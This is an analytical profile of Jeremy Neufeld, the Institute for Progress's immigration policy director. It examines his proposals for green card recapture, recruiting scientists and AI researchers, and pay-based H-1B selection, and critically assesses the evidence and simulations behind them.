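# Jeremy Neufeld and the case for skilled immigration as US technology policy

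## Neufeld's career and the US system for skilled immigrants

Jeremy Neufeld is Director of Immigration Policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank in Washington, D.C. He works on how the United States admits scientists, engineers and other skilled workers. He argues that the country draws many of the world's best students to its universities, then uses lotteries and decades-long queues to determine who stays. He wants the government to seek out top scientists and AI researchers, give scarce work visas to the best-paid applicants, and keep more foreign graduates of US universities. His work treats AI as a field in which countries compete for talent.

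### Education and early work

Neufeld has a B.S. in economics from the University of Maryland, College Park. Two older biographies, the Niskanen Center's *Jeremy L. Neufeld* and the Federation of American Scientists' *Jeremy Neufeld*, also describe him as an economics PhD student at George Mason University. A newer biography, the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Jeremy Neufeld*, lists the Maryland degree but doesn't mention a PhD.

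Before IFP, he was an immigration policy analyst at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank. Niskanen lists twenty pieces by him from April 2020 to October 2022. Several early ones deal with the pandemic, including a proposal to use leftover visas to bring in nurses and physicians. In the summer and fall of 2020, he argued for resettling people from Hong Kong, answered critics of refugee resettlement, and, with Ricky Schneider, wrote a study defending birthright citizenship, the rule that makes nearly everyone born on US soil a citizen. Another study, *The International Pursuit of Happiness*, was a policymakers' guide to migration and subjective well-being (how people rate their own lives). In a January 2021 article, he urged President Biden to keep a Trump-era rule on the H-1B, the main temporary work visa for jobs that need a college degree.

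Neufeld's range of topics had narrowed by the middle of 2021. All six of his pieces from June to October concern green cards (permanent residence in the United States) or the budget bill that Democrats hoped to use to change immigration law.

### Green cards that nobody gets

In *Stop the Incinerator*, the most substantial of the six, Neufeld, Milliken and Rand (2021) asked why the government fails to issue all the green cards Congress allows while more than a million people wait for one. Lindsay Milliken and Doug Rand were then at the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organization.

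Under limits Congress set in 1990, there are 140,000 employment green cards each year and, in practice, 226,000 for the family preference categories, which cover adult children and siblings of citizens and the close family of permanent residents. There is no limit for citizens' immediate relatives, meaning their spouses, minor children and parents. Unused family slots move to the employment side the next year, but unused employment slots almost never move to the family side. The number of immediate relatives has grown so much that the formula in the law held the family limit at its minimum of 226,000 in every year from 2001 to the time of the study, however many employment slots were left over. As a result, an employment slot that is still unused on September 30, the end of the fiscal year, is lost.

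The causes are mostly clerical. The State Department and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides applications, must coordinate and estimate how far forward to move the queue. They left 98,941 employment slots unused in 1999 and another 88,482 in 2003. They then improved, and between 2007 and 2019 they never lost more than 1,324 in a year. In March 2020 the pandemic closed consulates. A presidential proclamation also barred many applicants, and about 122,000 family slots rolled over to the employment side, nearly doubling its limit for 2021 to 262,281. The authors warned that the agencies could not process so many in time and that well over 100,000 might go unused that September.

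Their remedy was "recapture", or issuing the lost numbers in a later year, which Congress had already done in 2000 and 2005. They compared three versions. The narrowest, which they thought the executive branch could carry out alone, would deduct some slots that had already moved to the family categories. The second would extend the 2000 law to all unused employment slots since 1992, minus the 180,000 already recaptured. The third, from Biden's proposed U.S. Citizenship Act, would add unused family slots and would not deduct earlier recaptures.

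| Version | Green cards | New arrivals | Added GDP, 2022–2032 (low to high) | Net budget gain over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive action | 231,584 | 128,900 | $216 billion ($64–368 billion) | $90 billion |
| Extending the 2000 law | 339,206 | 61,983 | $104 billion ($31–177 billion) | $118 billion |
| U.S. Citizenship Act | 940,699 | 487,033 | $815 billion ($242–1,389 billion) | $363 billion |

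The second version yields more green cards than the first but brings in fewer than half as many new people. That's because 82% of employment green cards go to people already in the country, often on an H-1B. Only 18% go to newcomers, compared with 93% in the family categories.

The low GDP estimate comes from a model by the economist George Borjas, in which immigrants supply labor but no new ideas. The high one comes from a model by Giovanni Peri, in which they also raise productivity. The "likely" figure is the average of the two, and in every version it comes to about $1.7 million per arrival, because both models count people and ignore their education. Executive action beats the 2000 law on GDP only because the authors assumed that half of its slots would go to families. If all of them went to employment-based immigrants, the same arithmetic would give about $70 billion instead of $216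 billion. The budget estimates do account for age and education, and they put the 2000 law ahead.

Neufeld and colleagues call their estimates conservative, and they clearly are in one respect, because they leave out any gain from giving permanent status to people who already work in the country. But for the high estimate they divided all arrivals, including children, by total US employment, which raises the number by treating every newcomer as a worker. Part of any rise in GDP is also the newcomers' own pay.

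The legal case for acting without Congress looks weaker than the economic case. The paper cites as precedent a program that restored 144,999 slots the government had once used for Cuban refugees, but a footnote quotes the Justice Department's description, according to which the program began with a court order. An administration acting on its own initiative in 2021 would have had no such order. The paper also acknowledges that recapture is a one-time increase and that the queue would start growing again afterwards, a point the Niskanen Center repeated in a later statement for the record.

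### The Institute for Progress

Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney launched IFP in January 2022. Both came from the Progressive Policy Institute, where Watney's work included high-skilled immigration, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Caleb Watney*. Stapp had also been a technology policy fellow at Niskanen, according to the Institute for Progress' *Alec Stapp*.

In its launch essay, *Progress Is a Policy Choice* (2022), the Institute for Progress (IFP) said its mission was to speed up scientific, technological and industrial progress "while safeguarding humanity's future". It looked for problems that were important, neglected and tractable, a test taken from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The first three areas to pass were the way government funds science, biosecurity, and immigration. IFP argued that immigration was neglected because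 the fight over comprehensive reform had drawn attention away from smaller changes, many of which the executive branch could make by itself. Business groups mostly asked for more H-1B visas, which bind a worker to one company, and paid less attention to routes such as the O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability. This helps explain why so much of IFP's list *High-Skilled Immigration* is about measures such as interview waivers and renewing visas without leaving the country.

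Foundations pay for most of this. The largest grants on record come from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism. It gave $2,215,000 in October 2021, before the public launch, for work that included immigration policy (Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress*). Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress General Support* (2023) adds $9,341,660 over three years. The EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* lists early donors including the Future Fund, which gave $480,000; its backer Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crypto exchange FTX collapsed later in 2022; and Patrick and John Collison. On its *Team* page, the Institute for Progress also names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures and the Smith Richardson Foundation, and says it takes no money from corporations or foreign governments. That rule does not cover company owners such as the Collisons, who founded the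 payments company Stripe. Watney stepped down as co-CEO in 2026, and IFP's newer *High-Skilled Immigration* page lists him at Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name.

Neufeld moved to IFP around the time of the launch. His last solo article for Niskanen is from October 25, 2021, though a study he wrote with five co-authors, on training partnerships with Central America, came out there in October 2022. On February 8, 2022, IFP published *Immigration Powers American Progress* (2022), an essay that Neufeld later cited as his own. His title was Senior Immigration Fellow in August 2022, according to an introduction to a guest post by Neufeld and Stapp quoted on the blog Wash Park Prophet (2022), and he still had that title in the Institute for Progress' *January 2025 Update* (2025). He was signing as Director of Immigration Policy by October 2025, but had already led IFP's immigration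 work under the old title.

Neufeld shares that work at IFP with Violet Buxton-Walsh, the Immigration Fellow, and Amy Nice, the Distinguished Immigration Counsel. Nice had commented on *Stop the Incinerator*. She also leads a fund that, according to Open Philanthropy's *Fund for Global Talent Mobility High-Skilled Immigration Grants* (2024), supports groups promoting existing routes such as the O-1 and the J-1 exchange visa. Neufeld, Nice and the economist Michael Clemens wrote a 2025 working paper for the National Academies on how shutting out international students would affect the technical workforce and growth. Neufeld had written an earlier National Academies paper, on international talent flows, with Divyansh Kaushik. He worked with Milliken again in 2025, on the immigrant founders of AI companies.

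### From student visa to green card

Nearly all of Neufeld's proposals concern one route through the immigration system. In *Written Testimony of Jeremy Neufeld*, Neufeld (2026) described this route to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on March 18, 2026, and compared it to a funnel.

The system starts with the F-1, the visa for international students. About 350,000 to 400,000 new students arrive on it each year. After graduation they can apply for Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets them work for one year, or for three if their degree is in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). About 54% of F-1 graduates go into OPT, rising to 64% among STEM graduates. Most of the others go home without having worked in the United States.

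OPT gives graduates time to find an employer who will sponsor an H-1B. New H-1B visas are capped at 85,000 a year, but universities, their affiliates and non-profit research institutions are cap-exempt and can sponsor workers at any time. Other employers have to enter a lottery, and in 2025 they submitted more than 358,000 registrations. In a paper for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group, Neufeld (2025) put the odds at below one in three. The length of OPT matters because it affects how many times a graduate can enter. At odds of 30% per try, three tries give about a 66% chance of being selected.

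Eventually, 52% of STEM graduates on OPT move to an H-1B. Neufeld equates this with about one in four of all international graduates, which is roughly 52% of the 54% who enter OPT, adjusted for worse results outside STEM. The figures don't show how many of the other three quarters wanted to stay, because a funnel diagram doesn't separate graduates who leave because they lost the lottery from those who always meant to leave.

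An employer who sponsors an H-1B worker must pay at least the prevailing wage, a minimum that the Labor Department sets for each occupation and area. The department divides each occupation into four wage levels, from I for beginners to IV for the most senior. The name is misleading because the levels measure seniority within one occupation and area, so a Level I worker in a well-paid profession can earn far more than a Level IV worker in a badly paid one. This became important in March 2026, when the government replaced the purely random draw for H-1B visas with a weighted lottery that gives an applicant one to four entries according to wage level.

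An H-1B lasts three years, and the holder can renew it once. To stay longer, the worker normally needs an employer to sponsor a green card, which for most jobs means first showing the Labor Department that the employer tried in good faith to hire an American. Once approved, the worker still has to wait in line for the green card. In the summary of the Aspen paper, Neufeld (2025) calls the green card limits the final bottleneck, after the first one at the H-1B. The law allows 140,000 of these green cards a year, though in the testimony he says the government issues about 120,000. Fewer than half go to the workers themselves, because spouses and children count against the same limit. In 2019 the workers got 66,573.

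Each country is also normally limited to 7% of the total, so an applicant from India waits far longer than one from a small country with the same job and degree. Neufeld and colleagues cite a 2020 Cato Institute projection that the main Indian queue would take 84 years to clear, compared with 11 for the Chinese one. The 2022 IFP essay cites a Congressional Research Service estimate of 195 years for an Indian professional with an advanced degree who joined the queue at that point. Nobody will actually wait 195 years. Such numbers come from dividing the queue by the annual supply, and Cato's figure makes no allowance for people who give up or die, though Cato also expected nearly 200,000 Indians to die waiting.

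Those who wait renew their H-1B status year after year. Changing employers is harder for them than for permanent residents, and many of their spouses can't work. Their children often lose the right to stay at 21, even if they grew up in the United States.

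## The case for recruiting scientists and AI researchers as national strategy

Neufeld objects to these queues mainly because of what the United States loses through them. He argues that a small number of very talented people produce much of the world's new science and technology, and that most of them are born in other countries. US law does little to select them, he says, while rival governments have started recruiting them. He has made this case since 2022, but his reason for making it has shifted from progress in general to competition with China.

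### From progress to rivalry

*Immigration Powers American Progress*, Jeremy Neufeld's February 2022 essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), distinguishes two ways immigration makes an economy bigger. More workers produce more goods, but they don't make the economy grow faster in the long run. People who invent things or start companies can raise long-run growth, so IFP put innovation ahead of filling labor shortages. The essay mentions AI once, in a list with quantum computing and biotechnology. It warns that China could use scientific breakthroughs as a tool of authoritarianism, but also argues that the race for talent isn't zero-sum, because a mathematician who moves to the United States instead of Canada gets more done, which benefits the whole world.

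Seven weeks later, Neufeld (2022) wrote about China in *STEM immigration is critical to American national security* and backed a House bill to exempt people with advanced STEM degrees from the green card limits. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so for each percentage point China adds to the STEM share of its workforce, the United States would have to add about four to match it. Half of the workers with advanced STEM degrees in defense-related industries were foreign-born, compared with 34% in other industries. In May, Neufeld (2022) made the same case for computer chips in *Semiconductor Investments Won't Pay Off If Congress Doesn't Fix the Talent Bottleneck*. Congress passed chip subsidies that summer, but lawmakers dropped the green card exemption during negotiations, The Washington Times (2022) reported.

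Neufeld took much of this framing from others. The March essay quotes the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created by Congress, which had warned that the country might lose the competition for scientific talent. The chip essay relies on Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had estimated that immigrants would probably need to fill thousands of the jobs the subsidies created. CSET researchers were publishing on immigration and the AI workforce by 2019, more than two years before IFP opened.

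Neufeld's 2024 National Academies paper with Kaushik reported that the share of F-1 students asking to move to another visa status has fallen by more than a third since 2007, when it was 22%. In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, and the next month *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Oschinski, Feldgoise, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) offered eleven. Matthias Oschinski and Jacob Feldgoise worked at CSET, and the fourth author, Sophie Alcorn, is an immigration lawyer. Thirteen of the submission's sixteen footnotes cite CSET reports.

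By 2025, the goal included keeping talent away from competitors. In *Launching Project Paperclip 2.0 to Recruit Top Scientists*, Neufeld (2025) wrote that "denying a rival just a few top minds can reduce that rival's competitiveness". This differs greatly from the 2022 essay. The proposal was part of a collection of 27 policies from four organizations. Statecraft, an IFP newsletter, noted in its introduction to the collection that the organizations disagreed about tariffs. They could agree more easily on an argument about China than on one about the progress of humanity.

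### How strong the evidence is

Immigrants make up 16% of the US population but contribute a far larger share of its science. Neufeld told Congress that they have won 40% of the country's Nobel Prizes in science. *Closing America's Front Door* (O'Brien 2026) cites an estimate that high-skilled immigrants accounted for a third of US innovation between 1990 and 2016, more than half of it by making native-born colleagues more productive. It is harder to say how much more innovation a larger intake would bring. *Michael Clemens on Immigration and Innovation* (Esche 2026), which introduces a lecture by Neufeld's co-author, warns that "much is still unknown".

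Comparing similar people who moved to different countries is more useful. In *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy*, his paper for the Aspen group, Neufeld (2025) cites Ruchir Agarwal and colleagues, who found that migrant mathematicians of the same ability were two to three times as productive in the United States as in Canada. The 2022 essay describes a similar result for Britain, from a study that measured ability by scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But contestants take the Olympiad as teenagers, and American departments may have picked those who later improved fastest.

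There is less doubt that most talent starts out abroad. The United States has 4% of the world's people, and Kraus (2025) reports in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* that about 72% of elite AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in other countries.

US law chooses few immigrants for their skills, but Neufeld overstates the contrast with other countries. In his testimony, he compared the 7% of US green cards that go to people for their skills or job offers with an average of over 45% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 7% leaves out spouses and children. More seriously, the 45% comes from the 2022 essay, where it is the ratio of work immigrants to family immigrants. That ratio means work immigrants make up about 31% of the two groups combined, and a smaller share once refugees and others are included. A chart in the Aspen paper puts the US share, with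 spouses and children, at 15%. The US share is therefore perhaps half the OECD average, while the figures in the testimony imply it is less than a sixth.

Other governments are recruiting. Canada opened 10,000 places for skilled workers stuck in the US queue, and applicants requested all of them within 48 hours. China recruited top researchers through its Thousand Talents Plan, now called Qiming, and promised an immigration system for high-tech talent in the five-year plan it adopted in March 2026. But most of the people China has recruited so far were Chinese returning home. Neufeld told Congress that President Xi aims to compete with the United States for global talent by 2035. However, the sentence from Xi that he quotes in the Paperclip proposal refers to "talent competition in many areas" and doesn't mention the United States.

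Neufeld often compares two scientists to show what is at stake. Katalin Karikó, whose research led to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, came to the United States from Hungary in 1985, before a 1990 law set limits and 1998 rules added restrictions that would probably have kept her out. Erdal Arikan, a Turkish engineer who studied at Caltech and MIT, couldn't get a green card and went home. There he invented polar codes, a way of correcting errors in transmitted data that the Chinese company Huawei used in 5G. Neufeld says Arikan would be an American citizen today if he had faced the same system as Karikó, but Arikan did face that system. He finished his doctorate in 1985 and joined a university in Ankara in 1987, so the 1990 law didn't cause his departure, though losing him may well have hurt the United States.

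The rhetoric about AI researchers leaving after their doctorates also overstates the evidence. According to the Aspen paper, up to 80% of foreign doctoral graduates stay, and that rate has been fairly stable because universities are exempt from the H-1B cap. In a CSET survey of people with AI doctorates who had left the country, only a third called immigration constraints highly relevant to their decision.

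Neufeld has stronger evidence about what happens to those who stay. Only 7% of foreign-born PhDs do research and development at startups, compared with 16% of those born in the United States. Preference might explain some of this gap, but Catalina Amuedo-Dorantes and Delia Furtado found that after the H-1B limit began to bind in 2004, international graduates became more likely to work in academia, even outside their own field.

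### What the AI 50 count measures

The most quoted figure is that immigrants founded 60% of America's top AI companies. It comes from the Institute for Progress's *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025), in which Neufeld and Milliken examined the 42 US-based companies on the "AI 50", *Forbes*'s list of promising startups. Of these, 25 had at least one immigrant founder, including OpenAI (Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba) and Anthropic (Jack Clark).

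A company needs only one immigrant founder to qualify, and most startups have several founders, so the share of companies that qualify can be much higher than the share of founders who are immigrants. Huang, Arnold and Zwetsloot (2020), in *Most of America's "Most Promising" AI Startups Have Immigrant Founders*, calculated both shares for the 2019 list in a study for CSET. Immigrants made up 53 of the 125 founders (42%), but 33 of the 50 companies (66%) had at least one immigrant founder.

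Suppose that half of the 50 companies had two founders and half had three, which gives the right total. If immigrants made up only 16% of founders, their share of the population, and founders joined companies at random, about 35% of the companies would still have an immigrant founder. A fair baseline for the 60% is therefore closer to 35% than to the 16% Neufeld compared it with in his testimony. Immigrants were still heavily overrepresented among founders in 2019, at more than two and a half times their population share. For 2025, IFP's list of countries implies about 48 immigrant founders, but IFP doesn't give the total number of founders, so the immigrant share can't be calculated from the list.

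Even the share of founders wouldn't show what a change in policy would do, because everyone on these lists got into the country under the existing rules. To estimate the effect of another thousand green cards, one would need to know how many of the recipients would otherwise have left, how many of those would start companies if they stayed, and whether someone else would have started similar companies with the same investors' money. *Forbes* also picked founders who were already doing well, so the next thousand people admitted would differ from them.

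Studies of actual rule changes come closer to an answer. Takao Kato and Chad Sparber, whom Neufeld cites in the Aspen paper, studied the drop in the H-1B limit from 195,000 to 65,000 by comparing countries the limit affected with countries that trade agreements exempted. Average SAT scores among prospective students from the affected countries fell by 10 to 20 points, because fewer high scorers applied. This is good evidence that talented people respond to visa rules, though the effect is modest and concerns teenagers applying to college.

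### How the main proposals would work

Schedule A is a list of occupations that the Labor Department already accepts are short of workers, so employers who sponsor green cards for them don't have to look for an American first. In the 1960s it included engineers and scientists with PhDs. It now covers only nurses and physical therapists, and Oschinski and colleagues want to add AI occupations. As evidence of a shortage, they cite the growth in employment of computer research scientists, which rose by 73% between 2015 and 2019, and in their average pay, which rose by 27%, four times as fast as the national average. Those figures predate the boom in generative AI. Adding AI jobs would also create no new green cards, so an Indian researcher would finish the paperwork sooner but still join the same decades-long queue.

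The O-1A, the version of the extraordinary-ability visa that covers science and business, has no yearly limit, and about 10,000 people a year receive one. Some consular officers turn down startup founders who can't prove that they don't intend to immigrate. The submission proposes full "dual intent", which would let applicants openly plan to stay for good. This looks like one of the easiest changes on the list, since it needs only new regulations and guidance. It wouldn't help founders who have yet to succeed, because many qualify for the visa only after their company does well.

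Seven of the other proposals are smaller:

| Subject | Situation in March 2025 | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| "Special handling" | Universities can use their own hiring process to show that a foreign teacher was the best candidate | Extend this to employers hiring advanced AI talent, and to research staff |
| Visa renewal | Workers who travel abroad can wait months for a new visa | Allow renewal inside the country, the main method until 2004 |
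| International Entrepreneur Rule | Founders face slow processing | Add a faster premium service |
| Application processing | USCIS is still digitizing its system | Finish by 2027 and test AI tools to assist staff |
| Unused green cards | More than 300,000 have gone unused | Recapture them |
| Spouses of O-1A workers | They have no right to work | Let them work |
| Export controls | Rules are unclear for foreign inventors who want to start companies | Publish guidance |

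Project Paperclip 2.0 is more ambitious. The original Project Paperclip brought German scientists, some of whom had served the Nazi regime, to the United States after the Second World War. In Neufeld's version, government-funded research centers would develop ways to predict which foreign researchers would contribute most if they moved to the United States. Scientists at defense laboratories would regularly name the leading people in their fields, and officials would keep a database and send Congress a classified report. The Defense Department could start recruiting with a special set of 100 visas for its research projects. It uses only about 30% of those visas. The AI submission suggests looking for people worth poaching from Chinese AI labs.

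Congress would then create an Office of Talent Assessment in the Defense or State Department. The office would have 80 green cards a year for its recruits, with more for their families. It would help them find jobs, housing and schools, and would test different recruiting pitches. Neufeld notes that the original program did better once it sent German recruiters to German scientists.

Eighty green cards is less than 0.1% of the employment-based total, so the program would barely affect other applicants. Choosing the right eighty would be more difficult. Arikan published polar codes in 2009, more than twenty years after leaving the United States, and it is hard to imagine an official in 1987 predicting them. Neufeld addresses this partly by asking for authority to experiment, and he has also suggested scouting science prize winners and math olympiad medalists.

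Neufeld also wants Congress to create a limited number of merit green cards and give them to the highest-paid qualifying applicants, much as he would award H-1B visas. In the Aspen paper he was still considering a points system that scored applicants on things like education, salary and language. He also suggested lifting the limits for STEM PhDs, or for anyone with a job offer above a threshold such as $200,000. By his 2026 testimony he had settled on pay, because it is easy to observe and hard to fake. Rewarding degrees encourages colleges to sell them to people who mainly want a visa, as he says happened in Britain and Canada.

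Neufeld opposes the popular idea of abolishing the limit on each country's share of green cards unless Congress also raises the total. He cites a Congressional Research Service projection that, without such an increase, abolishing the limit would lengthen the wait for advanced-degree professionals from most countries from one year to 37 by 2030.

Salary is a poor measure of the value of some of the people Neufeld most wants to recruit. Karikó spent decades at universities and would probably have missed out under a salary ranking. Neufeld himself points out that companies have little reason to recruit people whose work mostly benefits others, which is also why these people's salaries understate their value. The Office of Talent Assessment could correct for this, but only for 80 people a year.

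### Spies, American workers and the White House

The obvious danger in recruiting from Chinese labs is espionage. Neufeld replies that a government choosing whom to recruit can pick low-risk candidates and vet them, though he warns that a "culture of suspicion" would drive people away. Kraus adds that AI companies can tighten their own security, and that China is already so close behind that it has little to gain from copying. The last point is weak, since a close rival can still learn a lot from one unpublished method. Vetting is a better answer, but it will be hardest for the researchers the submission singles out. Those who came for defense work would also have to wait, since security clearances generally require citizenship, which takes years after a green card.

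Others want the country to train Americans first. Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* reports this view, which is common among Trump's supporters, alongside Neufeld's founder count. Neufeld replies most fully in the chip essay, where he argues that training takes too long to staff factories that are about to open, and that experienced immigrants would teach American recruits. He adds that the industry has five jobs that don't need an advanced STEM degree for every one that does. The timing argument is persuasive for chip factories, but the five-to-one figure describes the existing workforce and doesn't show that each new engineer creates five jobs. Kraus is more candid about AI and accepts a real trade-off between leading the industry and reserving more of its jobs for native-born Americans. Neufeld's AI submission, Aspen paper and testimony don't discuss the risks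 of AI or whether it could replace skilled workers.

The Trump administration has mostly kept AI policy and immigration policy apart. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that "no one on the AI team will be working on immigration policy", and argued that the government should seal the border before discussing legal immigration. Asked in July 2025 how the administration would recruit the world's best AI talent, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios talked mainly about electricians and other tradespeople who build data centers. Trump's supporters don't seem to require this separation. Kraus cites a 2024 Pew poll in which 71% of them favored admitting more high-skilled immigrants. The administration's Gold Card offers faster green card approval for $1 million, but Indian and Chinese buyers might still wait years because of country limits. About a third of elite AI researchers come from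 those two countries.

Neufeld's proposals have made little headway. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan included training for skilled trades but no visa reforms. Under Biden, the Labor Department had asked for public comments on Schedule A, but the list still had no STEM occupations in March 2025. A year later Neufeld was still asking Congress to create the Office of Talent Assessment and the merit green cards. In October 2026 the Labor Department suspended several American companies from its green card program. ITIF, another Washington think tank, responded in *Don't Push Global Talent to America's Competitors* (2026) that the government should punish companies that abuse the system without making it harder for legitimate workers to stay.

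## Who should get an H-1B visa: chance, seniority or pay

Neufeld first argued for pay as a test of merit in a debate about the H-1B lottery. He has wanted to end the lottery since at least January 2021 but has changed his mind about what should replace it.

### From Trump's rule to a ranking by pay

In *Trump's One Immigration Reform That Biden Should Keep*, written shortly before Trump's first term ended, Neufeld (2021) defended a new rule that he said would give visas to "employers offering the largest salaries". A lottery gives a superstar and an entry-level worker the same chance, he argued, and companies waste money recruiting people who then lose. Firms that replace Americans with cheaper staff would no longer find it worthwhile. Congress could also tell each year whether the cap was too tight from the lowest salary that still won a visa.

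The rule instead used wage-level ranking. Officials would first select jobs that paid at least the top prevailing wage level for their occupation and area, then move down the levels, as DHS (2021) explained when it delayed the rule that February. This method can put a badly paid senior acupuncturist ahead of a well-paid junior surgeon. It also produces no single salary cutoff, so Neufeld's last argument didn't apply to the rule.

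Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, described the rule the same way, writing in a letter released by Durbin's office (2021) that it would "prioritize the highest-paid workers". Later that month, in *Niskanen Submits Comments on Delaying the Replacement of the H-1B Lottery*, Neufeld (2021) referred more accurately to "higher prevailing wage levels". He estimated that the rule would raise average H-1B earnings by more than $7,000, and that a one-year delay would cost over $6 billion in national income. The rule never took effect. A court held in September 2021 that Chad Wolf, who had approved it, was not lawfully the acting secretary of homeland security.

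In January 2025, Neufeld wrote in IFP's *Talent Recruitment Roulette* (2025) that it was "misleading" to call the 2021 rule wage-based, as he himself had done earlier. He now called it seniority-based ranking and recommended ranking applicants by actual pay, adjusted for age and regional prices. When DHS proposed the weighted lottery that September, he opposed it. In October, his formal comment, IFP (2025), suggested a compromise in which DHS would keep the weighted lottery but use pay to determine how many entries each applicant gets. DHS issued the final rule in December and still based entries on wage levels.

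### Where the 88% gain comes from

*Talent Recruitment Roulette* estimates that ranking applicants by pay would raise the economic value of the H-1B program by 88% without adding visas. Neufeld obtained USCIS records through a freedom of information request, including about 513,000 approved petitions for new H-1Bs under the cap. For each fiscal year from 2018 to 2023, he drew a pool of applicants as large as that year's demand from these petitions, then filled the visas under each selection rule. He ran the simulation 20,000 times. Lottery winners can reasonably stand in for losers because the winners were picked at random.

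Mean pay came to $97,000 under the lottery, $128,000 under wage-level ranking and $137,000 under compensation ranking. Neufeld then converted pay into output. Workers receive about 58% of national income, so he assumed that each dollar of pay goes with about $1.72 of GDP. For one group of new visa holders in its first year:

output = number of workers × mean pay ÷ labor share

With 85,000 workers, this gives 85,000 × $97,000 ÷ 0.58, or about $14.2 billion, under the lottery, and about $20.1 billion, or 41% more, under compensation ranking. Most of this output is the workers' own pay, though the calculation leaves out any inventions or companies that better-chosen workers would produce.

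To get from 41% to 88%, Neufeld projected ten years of new groups:

Y = (w × N ÷ λ) × Σᵢ Σₜ (1 + γ)^(i − t₀) × [(1 − ρ)(1 + η)]^(t − i)

Here w is mean starting pay, N is the number of visas and λ is the labor share. The sums run over each yearly group i and each year t that it works, and t₀ is the base year, 2019.5. Each group loses 10% of its members a year (ρ), and those who remain get 3% raises (η). Starting pay rises from one group to the next at rate γ.

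Only w and γ differ between the rules, so everything else, including an allowance for working spouses, cancels out in the percentage. Neufeld separately added $19 billion over ten years for recruitment costs that employers would no longer waste, but that is about 1.5% of the $1.3 trillion he expected the program to add under the lottery. The appendix implies that nearly all of the rise from 41% to 88% comes from γ, though Neufeld doesn't break the gain down this way. For that, starting pay would have to grow three to four percentage points a year faster under compensation ranking than under the lottery. By 2033, new visa holders would start on more than twice the pay of those a lottery would have picked.

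A bill by Durbin and Grassley would put graduates with advanced STEM degrees from US universities first in line for H-1B visas. In Neufeld's simulation, the bill slightly lowered mean pay, but he credited it with raising the program's value by about a third.

The data did show a difference in growth, but it may not last. When more people compete for the same number of visas, the best-paid 85,000 become a more select group, while random winners stay about as they were. Competition was rising quickly in those years. According to WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics*, eligible registrations rose from 269,424 for fiscal 2021 to 474,421 for fiscal 2023. More than a third of the later total were for people registered by several employers, so the increase overstates the growth in applicants. By 2026 registrations had fallen to 211,600. The 41% is a reasonable estimate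 of the immediate gain at the levels of competition Neufeld studied, but the 88% depends on competition continuing to rise for another decade.

### What the other rules have going for them

A lottery gives new graduates the same chance as people with twenty years' experience. The National Foundation for American Policy's *The Impact on International Students of Ending the H 1B Lottery* (2021) estimates that a student may be 54% more likely to get an H-1B under the lottery than under the 2021 rule. But that estimate comes from 170 cases at one law firm, and Neufeld's simulation found almost no change in the share of visas going to people already in the country, most of them students. A lottery also gives employers no reason to relabel a job or inflate its seniority. The lottery's worst abuse was employers entering the same people many times, which the government fixed before it abandoned the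 lottery. In the fiscal 2024 lottery, 408,891 registrations were for people with more than one. After USCIS began drawing people instead of registrations, the number fell to 7,828 for fiscal 2026.

Wage-level ranking makes the most sense as a way to protect American workers. A Level IV wage is around the 67th percentile of local pay in the same occupation, so an employer who has to pay that much can't easily use the visa to undercut local staff. For this reason, the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors lower immigration, asked DHS to bring back the 2021 rule in its paper *How The Trump Administration Can Strengthen Its New H-1B Reforms*. The Economic Policy Institute, which is close to labor unions, also wanted some form of wage-based selection, along with higher minimum wages.

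Compensation ranking doesn't offer the same protection. A software developer on $155,000 in San Francisco, where about two thirds of developers earn more, is at Level I but could outrank most applicants nationally. Such cases would be rare, though. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, simulated compensation ranking in *Projected Effects of the New (March 2026) H-1B Visa Lottery*, and Level I workers got only 2.5% of visas.

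The weighted lottery is a compromise that favors senior workers but gives everyone some chance, whereas ranking by wage level would have given Level I workers none. DHS said it wanted more visas to go to skilled, well-paid people while still letting employers hire at every level. That aim is sensible if wage levels measure skill, but Neufeld says they don't.

### Would the weighted lottery help outsourcing firms?

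Neufeld tested the proposal in IFP's *The “Wage Level” Mirage* (2025), published the day DHS announced it. He used registrations for fiscal 2021 to 2024 that Bloomberg had obtained by suing the government, and linked the winners to the wage levels their employers had certified to the Labor Department. The weighted lottery would have given large outsourcing firms 8% more visas and F-1 graduates 7% fewer. Median pay would have risen by 3%, from $92,000 to $95,000. Ranking applicants by compensation would have raised median pay by 52%, to $140,000, and cut the outsourcing firms' visas by more than 60%.

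Outsourcing firms pay less than other employers, with a median salary of $90,000 in fiscal 2024 against $98,000 elsewhere, but their average worker would have had about 19% more entries in the lottery. This is because they mostly hire mid-career staff in lower-paid computer jobs, at Levels II and III, while other companies hire more beginners at Level I. An applicant's number of entries equals their wage level, which averaged 2.24 at outsourcing firms and 1.89 at other companies.

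Employers had certified an OpenAI researcher with a PhD and a $280,000 salary at Level II, and a landscape architect earning $36,090 at Level IV. Neufeld acknowledges that these cases are not typical, but wage levels explained only 22% of the variation in salaries. Employers can also manipulate the levels. If the San Francisco developer's employer called the job "computer programmer", the same $155,000 would count as Level IV and earn four entries.

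Penn Wharton used the same Bloomberg data in February 2026 and got a more favorable result. Its model predicted that the weighted lottery would raise mean pay by 8.5%, from $112,309 to $121,863. The share of visas going to F-1 graduates would fall by 1.5 percentage points, and the computer-services industry's share by 3.2 points. The table converts these percentage-point changes into percentage changes to make them comparable with Neufeld's revised October figures.

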